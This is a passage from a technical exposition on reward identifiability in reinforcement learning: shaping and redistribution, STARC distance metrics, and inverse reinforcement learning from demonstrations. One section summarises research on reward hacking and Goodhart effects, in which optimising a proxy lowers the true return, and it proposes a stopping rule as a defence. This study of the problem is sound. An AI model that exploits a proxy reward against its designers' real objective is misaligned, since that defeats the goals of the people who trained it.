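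Adding a constant k to every reward is a special case, with Φ = −k/(1 − γ) in every state. If runs end, the last term doesn't vanish by itself, so Φ has to be 0 in the final states. Setting Φ to 5 at the depot and 0 elsewhere lowers every payment by 5, so the returns under R1 become 6, 3 and −1. But setting Φ to 8 at Z would raise the return of c from 4 to 12 and make it the best action.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the potential form is also necessary, since any other bonus may lead to suboptimal policies unless one assumes more about the process. This result applies to a bonus that must preserve optimal policies for every reward and every environment. Particular pairs of reward functions can still rank policies the same way in every environment without being related by shaping or scaling. For example, one reward function might give 11 for reaching X by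 action b, 5 for reaching Y by b and nothing for anything else, while another swaps the 11 and the 5. Whatever the probabilities of b's outcomes, both rank policies by how often they take b.

### Redistribution and the full list

The second harmless change, positive scaling, multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The third, S′-redistribution, changes the rewards across an action's possible next states while keeping their average the same. The first section gave an example, in which the rewards for b were 13 at X and 3 at Y instead of 11 and 5. S′-redistribution can also change the reward for an impossible transition, such as reaching Z by b, to any number.

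Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a fixed environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

Counting dimensions helps explain why. A process with 10 states and 4 actions has 400 combinations of state, action and next state, so a reward function consists of 400 numbers. Only the 40 averages, one per state-action pair, affect expected returns, which leaves 360 dimensions for redistribution. A potential has one number per state, so shaping accounts for another 10. The remaining 30 match the 30 dimensions of the polytope of occupancy measures from the previous section. Any change along those 30 raises some policies' returns relative to others, and the whole ranking is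 preserved only if the change multiplies all the differences in return by the same positive factor.

If only the optimal policies have to stay the same, far more changes are allowed. An optimality-preserving transformation starts by choosing a new value ψ(s) for each state. It then picks any reward R′ such that

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a was already optimal in s. Here E averages over the next state S′. Optimal actions must achieve the new value exactly, and all others may fall short of it by any amount. At the depot, returns of 11, 8 and 4 can become 2, −5 and 1, or 11, 10.9 and −1,000.

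The table compares several reward functions with R1:

| Reward function | Returns of a, b, c | Same best policy | Same ranking of all policies | Same ranking whatever the odds of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 doubled | 22, 16, 8 | yes | yes | yes |
| R1 minus 5 at every place | 6, 3, −1 | yes | yes | yes |
| R1 with 13 and 3 for b | 11, 8, 4 | yes | yes | no |
| R1 with −1 at Y | 11, 5, 4 | yes | no | no |
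| R2 | 0, 2, 4 | no | no | no |

### Invariance partitions

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use these transformations to work out which data are good enough for which purpose. They describe a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward function and returns what a learner would observe with unlimited data, such as an optimal policy. The invariance partition of f groups together all reward functions that give the same output. A learner can find the group that contains the true reward function but has no evidence for choosing among the functions in that group.

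A use of the reward has an invariance partition too. If the use is to find the best policy, any reward function in the same group as the true one gives the same result. A data source can identify the reward precisely enough for a use if each of the source's groups fits inside one of the use's groups. Formally, a data source f is no more ambiguous than a use g if f(R) = f(R′) always implies g(R) = g(R′).

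Let f return the ranking of all policies at the depot, and let g return only the best action. R1 and its version with −1 at Y are in the same group under g but different groups under f. Here g is more ambiguous than f, because a driver can find the best action from the ranking but can't reconstruct the ranking from the best action.

If two reward functions give the same f, then anything computed from f is also the same for both. The Q-function, for example, gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and following some policy afterwards. It averages over next states, so it is the same for payments of 11 and 5 as for 13 and 3. Optimal policies and the standard models of imperfect choice, which the section on demonstrations covers, can be calculated from Q-functions, so no amount of data from them can distinguish these two reward functions.

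Sometimes neither of two sources is at least as informative as the other. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves strictly less ambiguity than either leaves alone. Within one environment this helps less than one might hope, because most sources have similar blind spots. Data from a second environment can do more. If the driver learns that b averages 8 when X and Y are equally likely, and 10.4 when b reaches X nine times in ten, she has two equations for the two payments:

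0.5x + 0.5y = 8 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 10.4.

The only solution is x = 11 and y = 5.

### Using a learned reward in a new environment

Suppose the driver learned the reward under the even odds and settled on 13 and 3 for b. She could not have detected the error from expected returns. If the odds then change so that b reaches X nine times in ten, the true expected return of b rises to 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 5 = 10.4, still below the 11 that a returns. Her reward function gives 0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 3 = 12, so she switches to b and loses an average of 0.6 per trip.

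The error can be much larger. Payments of 123 at X and −107 at Y also average 8 under even odds, but they average 100 under the new odds. Payments of −2 at X and 18 at Y average 8 under even odds and 0 under the new ones. Whenever the two sets of odds differ, the driver can solve two equations in two unknowns to find payments that have the right average under the old odds and any chosen average under the new ones.

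Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove this for every finite process. The true reward function, the old and new transition probabilities, and a table of target numbers, one for each state-action pair, can all be arbitrary. Some S′-redistribution of the true reward under the old probabilities will have the target averages under the new ones, for every pair whose probabilities have changed. If the probabilities have changed for every pair, data that can't distinguish a reward from its S′-redistributions don't constrain which policies are optimal under the learned reward in the new environment.

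Skalse and Abate find a similar problem when the discount factor changes. Shaping with γ = 0.9 is harmless for an agent that discounts at 0.9. An agent that discounts at 0.95 sees the same bonus as

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.95Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.05Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is shaping that does not change which policies are optimal for this agent, but the rest is a penalty of 0.05Φ(s′) each time the agent arrives in s′. If Φ is 1,000 there, the penalty is 50. Since the old data are consistent with any Φ, they are consistent with any pattern of such penalties and bonuses. The only exceptions are processes in which actions don't affect what happens next.

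These results hold for arbitrarily small changes only because rewards can be arbitrarily large. If b reaches X 51% of the time instead of 50%, a reward function that gives b an average of 12 has to pay 208 at X and −192 at Y. A driver who knows that all payments lie between 0 and 16 can rule this out. Her estimate for b must then lie between 7.84 and 8.16, and the true value is 8.06. So the data alone guarantee nothing in a new environment, but modest assumptions about the size of rewards can limit the error that small changes cause.

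The theorem about transition probabilities also depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note that S′-redistribution changes nothing if a reward can depend only on the current state and action. This restriction removes the ambiguity but doesn't solve the driver's problem, because a single reward of 8 for b is still wrong once the odds change. Attaching rewards to the place reached works at the depot only because a fixes the payment at X. Without a, a driver who knew only b's average would again be unable to tell whether the payments were 11 and 5 or 13 and 3.

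### Measuring distance with STARC

A learned reward function is rarely equivalent to the true one, so it helps to know how far off it is. The Euclidean distance between their reward values is a poor guide. R1 and 100 R1 can be far apart by this measure, yet they rank all policies identically. The distance between 0.001 R1 and −0.001 R1 is much smaller, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, short for "standardised reward comparison", remove the irrelevant differences before measuring anything. First they replace each reward function by a standard representative of all those that differ from it only by shaping and redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any policy, calculate its expected return V(s) from each state, and set

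C(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the terms with V remove shaping. In the depot example, suppose the policy chooses each action with probability 1/3. Under R1, its expected return is (11 + 8 + 4)/3, or about 7.67, and no reward follows arrival. The standardised values of a, b and c are therefore 3.33, 0.33 and −3.67. Under R2, the expected return is 2 and the standardised values are −2, 0 and 2.

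The second step removes positive scaling by dividing each list by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. This gives (0.67, 0.07, −0.74) for R1 and (−0.71, 0, 0.71) for R2. The last step takes half the ordinary distance between them, which always lies between 0 and 1. Here it is 0.999, so R1 and R2 are almost exact opposites. The distance is slightly below 1 because R1 ranks b above an even coin toss between a and c, while R2 ranks b and the coin toss equally.

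Other choices for each step give a family of STARC metrics, all of which are 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. R1 and its version with −1 at Y share a best action but are 0.23 apart on the metric just used. Two unrelated reward functions in a large process usually give nearly perpendicular lists. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives their distance as about 0.5, but half the distance between perpendicular lists of Euclidean length 1 is √2/2, or about 0.71.

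The metrics are useful because they limit regret. Let R be the true reward function and R̂ the one that the agent uses. If R̂ rates policy π′ at least as highly as π, then

J_R(π) − J_R(π′) ≤ U · (max J_R − min J_R) · d(R, R̂),

where d is the distance and U is a positive constant. The left side is the true return lost by moving from π to π′, and the bracket is the full range of true returns. The bound covers every move that R̂ approves of, including a move from the best policy under R to the best under R̂. Under the changed odds, R1 and its version with 13 and 3 are about 0.10 apart, and the driver who switches from a to b loses 0.6 out of a range of 7, or 9%.

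A matching lower bound, with a smaller constant, ensures that a large distance always corresponds to some substantial loss. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that any two metrics with both bounds agree up to constant factors, so a better such metric can improve only the constants. These constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 may be harmless in one process and serious in another.

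Skalse and Abate use the distance to restate the transfer problem. If the transition probabilities differ for even one state and action, reward functions that the old data can't separate may be as much as 1 apart in the new environment, the largest distance possible. In the depot example, a single change is enough, because one redistribution makes b worth a million under the new odds and another makes it worth minus a million. The gap of 7 between a and c is negligible next to those values, so the two reward functions are nearly opposite.

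An earlier metric, EPIC, doesn't use transition probabilities, so it removes shaping but not redistribution. Its regret bound grows with the size of the reward's entries, not with the range of returns that policies can achieve, so huge entries on impossible transitions make the bound useless. Another metric, DARD, uses the transition probabilities but was introduced without a proven regret bound.

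Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random processes with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC metric most similar to them. Measuring lengths by sums of absolute values instead of squares raised this to 0.873. In a simulated robot arm with continuous states, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates put four altered reward functions in the expected order, but gave about 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 2, for a shaped copy whose true distance was 0. With that much noise, the method can rank candidates, but its distances aren't accurate enough to use in the regret bound.

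### Low average error and high regret

Engineers often check a learned reward by its average error on held-out data. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues object that this shows accuracy only in situations like those in the data. An agent that maximises the learned reward moves away from these situations and towards ones that the learned reward overrates.

In the depot example, suppose R1 is the true reward and drivers in the records choose c once in 800 trips. Suppose also that a learned reward function is exact everywhere except at Z, where it gives 12 instead of 4. Its average error on the records is only 8/800 = 0.01, but a driver who maximises it takes c every day and loses 7 per trip, the most that any policy can lose.

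A simple calculation shows what would be enough. If no single reward is off by more than ε, no policy's expected return is off by more than ε/(1 − γ), because the discounted steps sum to 1/(1 − γ). Choosing by the learned reward then costs at most twice that. An average error of ε allows a single error as large as ε/p, where p is the share of the data taken up by the rarest transition. So the regret is at most

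2ε / (p(1 − γ)).

For any fixed p above zero, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But in a process with a million transitions, p is at most one in a million, and the average error must be even smaller for the guarantee to apply. If some transition never appears in the data, no level of average error guarantees low regret.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

A reward function at some distance from the true one might still be safe to optimise, provided that increasing the return under it never lowers the true return. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. If two reward functions are unhackable, raising the return under one can never lower it under the other. One of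 the two is usually a proxy, which stands in for the true reward function.

Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. The attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because any set of rooms it ranks above another is truly worth at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Ignoring small differences in value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

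These safe proxies depend on the robot having only eight possible policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if the agent may use any policy, including those that randomise, an unhackable pair must either rank all policies identically or include a reward function that rates all policies the same. Both expected returns are linear functions on the polytope of occupancy measures. Unless one is constant or both increase in exactly the same direction, one rises and the other falls in some direction. The agent can take a small step in that direction from any policy that gives every action some probability. The result also holds if the agent may use only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow such a step.

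In the depot example, suppose R1 is the true reward function and the proxy gives 8 at Z instead of 4. The proxy returns for a, b and c are 11, 8 and 8. Among the three pure actions, the proxy ties b and c but never reverses the true ranking. But a policy that chooses a with probability 0.1 and c otherwise has a return of 8.3 under the proxy and 4.7 under R1, so the proxy ranks it above b, which has a return of 8 under both.

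Skalse, Howe and colleagues state that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If the driver can choose only between a and c, any reward function that values them differently either agrees with R1 or reverses it, so R1 has no such partner. The paper also studies agents with the right reward but the wrong transition probabilities. Wrong probabilities can also reverse preferences, and restricting the agent to finitely many policies doesn't always leave a safe approximation.

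Skalse, Howe and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using these rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deploying it. They acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal in the ranking of two policies, however small the reversal and however unlikely the agent is to find those policies. An agent learning to wash dishes won't find a policy that solves climate change, so a proxy that fails to value that policy does no harm. The theorem rules out perfect safety for nearly every proxy, but it doesn't measure how much true reward is typically lost.

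### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it typically means that training on a proxy first raises the true return and later lowers it. Karwowski and colleagues explain this by the shape of the polytope. They measure the distance between two reward functions with another STARC metric, the angle between them after removing the parts that don't affect the ranking of policies.

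Training that always moves in the direction of fastest proxy improvement follows a path of straight segments. The path starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true return if the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it turns and follows the face. The true return may fall along this new direction.

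This happens to the driver with the wrong payments for b. Under the changed odds, the true returns of a, b and c are 11, 10.4 and 4, and the proxy returns are 11, 12 and 4. She starts by choosing each action a third of the time, then changes her choices to raise the proxy return as fast as possible.

| Point on the path | Probabilities of a, b, c | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 9.00 | 8.47 |
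| Path reaches the edge | 7/15, 8/15, 0 | 11.53 | 10.68 |
| End | 0, 1, 0 | 12.00 | 10.40 |

At first she shifts from c towards both a and b, and the proxy and true returns both rise. Once c reaches zero, she can raise the proxy return further only by shifting from a to b, which lowers the true return.

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated grid worlds, cliff-walking tasks, random processes and trees. In each, they drew two random reward functions, set a random selection of the values to zero, and made one function the true reward. They used ten mixtures of the two as proxies, at increasing distances from the true reward. They trained on each proxy with a bonus for acting randomly, and strengthened the optimisation by reducing that bonus. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true return rose and then fell. The effect therefore doesn't require a specially designed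 example, but the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs in practice, because the percentage depends on how they generated the rewards and real proxies aren't random mixtures.

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, some reward function within θ of the proxy falls exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. The cosine can be calculated without knowing the true reward, because it is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved in the polytope, divided by the length of the standardised proxy. So the agent stops as soon as

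(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the standardised proxy).

The driver's standardised proxy is (2, 3, −5), which has length 6.16. Her gain per unit of distance is also 6.16 on the first segment, but drops to 0.71 along the edge. The angle between her proxy and the true reward is 11 degrees, so the threshold is sin 11° × 6.16, or about 1.18. Since 0.71 is below this threshold, the rule stops her at the edge with a true return of 10.68. If she believed the angle was at most 5 degrees, the threshold would be 0.54, and she would carry on to b.

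In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, stopping by this rule prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops when the reward under any function within the angle would begin to fall, even though the true reward would often have kept rising. The loss was smaller when the angle θ was small. This angle must be estimated separately, for example from the amount of data behind the proxy or an expert's judgement of some policies, and an estimate that is too low can leave the agent without protection.

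## What demonstrations reveal about the reward

An agent can bound that angle only from evidence about the reward, and the most studied kind of evidence is behaviour. An observer watches a demonstrator, someone who knows the reward and acts on it, and works out which reward functions would explain the demonstrator's choices. How many functions remain depends on how good the observer assumes those choices are.

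### The inequalities of Ng and Russell

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrator is optimal. Take a finite process whose reward R(s) depends only on the state, and label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 everywhere. Let Pₖ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action k. The value of the policy in each state is the reward there plus the discounted value of the next state:

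V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The inverse matrix is the successor representation from the section on expected returns, which lists the expected discounted visits to each state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, continues from Bellman's condition: a policy is optimal exactly when switching to another action for one step never does better. So for every other action k, and in every state,

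R + γP₁V ≥ R + γPₖV.

R cancels, and substituting for V gives

(P₁ − Pₖ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

With 10 states and 4 actions, these are 30 linear inequalities on 10 numbers. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies them whatever the policy and the process, because it makes the left side 0. Every policy is optimal under such a reward.

At the depot, write x, y and z for the payments at X, Y and Z. If the driver takes a, the inequalities are

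x − (x + y)/2 ≥ 0 and x − z ≥ 0,

which reduce to x ≥ y and x ≥ z. X pays at least as much as Y and Z, and the observer learns nothing else. That is enough to choose R1 over R2. But if each payment could be anything from 0 to 16, a third of the possibilities remain, and they include rewards that favour Y over Z and rewards that favour Z over Y.

### Three models of the demonstrator

An optimal driver takes action a every day whether it is better by 3 or by 300, so her choices show which action is better but not by how much. Two other behavioural models assume she takes better actions more often but doesn't always take the best one. Both have a parameter β that sets how reliably she chooses well.

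A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, minus the best possible return. A maximum causal entropy demonstrator maximises expected return plus a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of her choices, a measure of their randomness. She takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where

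Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γ · (1/β) log Σₐ′ exp(βQ(S′, a′))].

The two models agree at the depot, where there is only one choice to make. Under R1 with β = 1/2, both give probabilities of 79.8%, 17.8% and 2.4% for a, b and c. They differ when one choice leads to another. Suppose the driver first chooses between the depot and a fixed job that pays 11. A Boltzmann-rational driver values the depot at 11, as if she were sure to take a there, so she picks each option half the time. A maximum causal entropy driver also counts the bonus for her later choice, so she values the depot at 2 log(e^5.5 + e^4 + e^2), or about 11.45, and picks it 56% of the time.

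An observer who knows β can recover the returns from the probabilities. The gap in return between a and b is 2 log(79.8/17.8) = 3, and the gap between a and c is 2 log(79.8/2.4) = 7. Hence x − y = 6 and x − z = 7, so the payments are 11, 5 and 4 up to a constant added to all three. This works because the driver sometimes takes a worse action, and how often she does so shows how much worse it is. If β is unknown, the observer cannot determine the scale of the reward, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves her behaviour unchanged.

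| Demonstrator | Choices under R1 | Payments that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with ties broken in any way | always a | x at least as large as y and z |
| Optimal, sometimes taking every best action | always a | x larger than y and z |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy, β = 1/2 | 79.8%, 17.8%, 2.4% | 11, 5 and 4, plus any constant |

The middle row excludes the zero reward, under which the driver would sometimes take b or c. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that, in general, an optimal policy of this kind determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, while behaviour under either noisy model determines it only up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither of these last two transformations changes how policies rank in the same environment, so noisy behaviour is enough to rank every policy there, whereas optimal behaviour identifies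 only the best ones.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write out the whole family for the maximum causal entropy model. For rewards on state-action pairs, choose any function v of states and set

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)].

They prove that under this reward π is the demonstrator's policy and v is her value function, and that no rewards of any other form fit. The policy alone doesn't constrain v, so one number per state remains unknown, as with the potentials in the previous section. At the depot, setting v = 11.45 recovers the rewards 11, 8 and 4 for the three actions, while v = 0 gives −0.45, −3.45 and −7.45.

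### Trajectories show less than the policy

So far the observer has known the whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states she never enters, but records of behaviour contain only the states she visits. Suppose Y has two onward roads with further payments p and q, and the optimal driver would take the p road if she were at Y. Her full policy implies p ≥ q. Her trajectories all end at X and imply only that y plus the larger onward payment is at most x. With x = 11, the larger onward payment could be 1,000 and still fit the records, as long as y is −989 or less. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues find more generally that rewards in unvisited states can vary almost freely, provided that the rewards for entering those states compensate.

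Noisy demonstrators have some chance of taking every action, so with unlimited data their trajectories reveal the policy in every reachable state. With limited data, some reachable states may never appear. If the driver can reach a state only by making three choices in a row that each have a 2.4% chance, she gets there about once in 70,000 runs.

### Dynamic discrete choice

Econometricians derived the same results from different assumptions. In a dynamic discrete choice model, the agent is fully rational, but each action's reward includes a random shock that she sees and the analyst doesn't. In Rust's 1987 model of bus maintenance, for example, the agent chooses whether to replace an engine. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the probability that an action is best is proportional to the exponential of its value. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture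 Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that, with the shocks suitably scaled and centred, the equations are identical to those of the maximum causal entropy model, so no one can distinguish the two models using only data on states and actions.

They can still lead to different advice. If the driver takes b and c by mistake, she earns about 10.3 per trip under R1, and always taking a would raise this to 11. If she takes b and c on days when she knows something the analyst doesn't, such as that the road to X is blocked, her average including the shocks is 11.45, and always taking a would lower it by 0.45.

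Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that choices identify the reward only up to shaping, and says that econometricians usually remove the remaining ambiguity by choosing an "anchor" action and treating its reward as known in every state. They first compute the differences between action values from the logarithms of the choice probabilities. The anchor's known reward then gives one linear equation per state, and they solve these equations for the value function and use it to compute the other rewards. If action c is the anchor and its reward is set to 0, the three actions at the depot get rewards of 7, 4 and 0.

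Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, which is right for a fixed environment. But if the anchor's true reward varies from state to state, the recovered reward differs from the true one by a shaping term. Such terms distort choices when the discount factor changes, as the previous section showed, and they can also do so when the transition probabilities change.

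Comparing the returns of two policies in the same environment requires no anchor. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the logarithm of the observed policy as a stand-in reward, which is the v = 0 case above. This stand-in gives the correct difference in return between any two such policies. At the depot, −0.45 and −3.45 differ by 3, as do 11 and 8. The paper also gives confidence intervals for such quantities without assuming a particular formula for the reward.

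### Several environments or discount rates

An observer who can change the environment learns more about the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is constant rewards and rescaling, and the second is that the observed choices may not distinguish between two substantive rewards. They show that an observer who is free to design environments needs only a small number of them to remove the second.

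Suppose the observer offers an optimal driver a choice between a sure trip to Y and a road that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise. Under R1 she switches to the uncertain road when 11p + 4(1 − p) exceeds 5, which happens at p = 1/7. The observer can locate this switch to within a thousandth in ten trials by choosing each new p halfway between the known limits. A switch at 1/7 means that Y's payment lies a seventh of the way from Z's to X's, so only the scale and a constant remain unknown. In a related problem that Amin, Jiang and Singh call repeated inverse reinforcement learning, a machine acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever its choice surprises the person. The goal is to keep the number of surprises low.

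With noisy demonstrators, two environments or two discount rates can be enough to identify the reward. Suppose X pays p on arrival and q a day later, and Z pays nothing. The choices of a driver with γ = 0.9 show that X is worth 10 more than Z, so p + 0.9q = 10. This is true if p = 10 and q = 0, but also if p = 1 and q = 10. A second driver has the same reward but γ = 0.5, and her choices show that p + 0.5q = 6. Solving the two equations gives p = 1 and q = 10.

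Cao and colleagues state the condition under which this works in general. Adding w(s) − γE[w(S′)] to the reward doesn't affect the first demonstrator's behaviour, and adding w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S′)] doesn't affect the second's, where the tildes mark her discount rate and transition probabilities. A change that can be written in both ways goes unnoticed in both sets of data. They call the pair "value-distinguishing" if

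w(s) − γE[w(S′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(S′)] for all states and actions

only when w or w̃ is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant.

With 10 states and 4 actions, this is a system of 40 equations in 20 unknowns. Constant functions always solve it, so its rank, the number of independent equations, is at most 19, and the condition holds when the rank is exactly 19. The rank is lower if, for instance, actions have no effect on the next state, because both sides of the equation then depend only on s, and for any w there is a w̃ that matches it. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a rank condition of this kind, which is easy to check, is necessary and sufficient. It also gives conditions under which data from several experts are enough to train an optimal agent in a new environment even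 though the reward stays ambiguous.

Meeting the condition only narrowly is of little use, because a small estimation error can greatly change the inferred values of p and q. If the second driver's discount factor were 0.89, the correct equation would be p + 0.89q = 9.9. Estimating 9.8 instead of 9.9 would double q to 20 and turn p into −8. The method also requires both demonstrations to reflect the same reward, which is more plausible for one driver on two road networks than for two drivers who differ in patience. The observer must also know the discount factors, and van der Laan and colleagues note that choices alone don't identify them.

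A deadline can make a second demonstrator unnecessary. On the last step, the agent weighs only the immediate reward and any terminal reward, while on earlier steps it also weighs later rewards. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward function is the same at every step and the terminal reward is known, the policy's changes over time can determine the reward function up to a constant. The agent must be able to reach every state at one common time, and its possible action sequences must produce as many linearly independent vectors of expected discounted visits as there are states. A van that always alternates between morning and afternoon states does not meet the first condition. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every morning reward and subtracting 10 from every afternoon reward never changes its behaviour.

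### The feasible set as a learning target

Often there is only one demonstrator in one environment. In 2021 Metelli and colleagues proposed that the learner should then estimate the entire feasible set, which for an optimal demonstrator with policy π_E is

{R : J_R(π_E) = max J_R(π) over all policies π}.

The set is well defined, so one can ask how much data is needed to estimate it. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) reviews results for a learner that can query any state for the demonstrator's action and for sample transitions. Metelli and colleagues published an algorithm in 2023 whose sample requirement grows at most with the square of the number of states. They also proved that every algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with the number of states.

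Assuming a simple reward doesn't always reduce the number of demonstrations needed to learn the feasible set. Suppose a driver starts each day at one of 1,000 depots, chosen at random, and either goes out or stays in. Going out earns θ at every depot, staying in earns 0, and θ lies between −1 and 1. If the driver goes out at every depot, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If she stays in at one depot and goes out at the rest, both actions must be optimal, so θ is exactly 0. An observer who has seen her go out at 999 depots still can't tell which of these cases holds. Lazzati and colleagues use essentially this argument to prove that learning the feasible set can require at least one sample per state, even in linear MDPs.

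The trouble comes from treating a reward that fails by a hair like one that fails completely. Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of incompatibility, the return that the demonstrator would be giving up if R were the true reward:

max J_R(π) − J_R(π_E).

If the driver takes a, the incompatibility is 0.1 for payments of 11, 5 and 11.1, and 4 for R2. The feasible set excludes both. In the example with 1,000 depots, one exception raises the incompatibility of θ = 1 from 0 to only 0.001, so a few unchecked depots hardly matter.

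Their algorithm takes one reward at a time and reports whether its incompatibility is below a chosen threshold. To learn the transition probabilities well enough, it needs about H³S²A/ε² episodes of length H for S states and A actions, or about H⁵d²/ε² in a linear MDP with d features. The second figure equals the number of episodes given earlier for reward-free exploration, as one might expect, since the algorithm must work for any reward. The measure doesn't exclude degenerate rewards, though. The zero reward is perfectly compatible with any demonstrations, and dividing R2 by 100 reduces its incompatibility from 4 to 0.04.

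### Imperfect demonstrators

The feasible set extends to suboptimal demonstrators whose loss has a known bound. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) declare a bound ε on the return each demonstrator loses, keep the rewards under which her loss is within that bound, and intersect these sets across demonstrators. Suppose a driver takes a 80% of the time and b otherwise, and the declared bound is 0.6, her true loss under R1. Under every remaining reward, the loss from always taking a is at most 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The observer therefore learns that a is nearly optimal even though the driver's own behavior is not optimal.

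Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the intersection. Kim and colleagues show that the intersection gets strictly smaller if the new demonstrator spends a share α of her time on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before and her bound is below α divided by the number of pairs visited so far. With 20 pairs visited and α = 0.1, this condition requires a bound below 0.005, on a scale where the rewards sum to 1.

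They also prove that no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal if the group is varied enough, meaning that for every reward that misjudges the optimal policy, some demonstrator's constraint rules it out. An observer can't check this directly without knowing the optimal policy. Kim and colleagues construct data on which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error, while the intersection comes arbitrarily close to the right set.

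The method is vulnerable to errors in the declared bounds. If someone declares that a driver who always takes b loses at most 2, when she really loses 3, the intersection excludes R1, and further demonstrations can't restore it. Constant rewards always remain in the intersection, so the learner still needs a rule for avoiding them.

### How fast the error falls

Estimating one reward under a noisy model can take far less data than estimating a set. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies the maximum causal entropy model with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It shows that the squared error in the weights and the excess mismatch between the learned and demonstrated trajectories both fall in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. Earlier guarantees on the mismatch fell as 1/√n. Going from 100 trajectories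 to 1,000 therefore cuts the mismatch bound tenfold instead of about threefold.

The result doesn't require the demonstrator to visit every state, and it holds for infinite state spaces. The 1,000 depots are not a problem here, because a noisy driver's behaviour changes smoothly with θ and every depot provides information about the same θ. The main condition is that every change in the weights must affect behaviour. This fails with one feature for each of X, Y and Z, because adding a constant to all three payments doesn't change behaviour, but fixing the payment for Z at 0 makes the condition hold.

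Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, when transitions are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for estimating the weights by more than logarithmic factors. They leave open whether any practical algorithm uses the data as efficiently as possible when transitions are random.

### Rewards that change over time

All of this assumes a fixed reward function. If the reward can change at every step, the free function v can change too, and constantly shifting preferences can explain any noisy policy. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) considers two assumptions that restrict this freedom.

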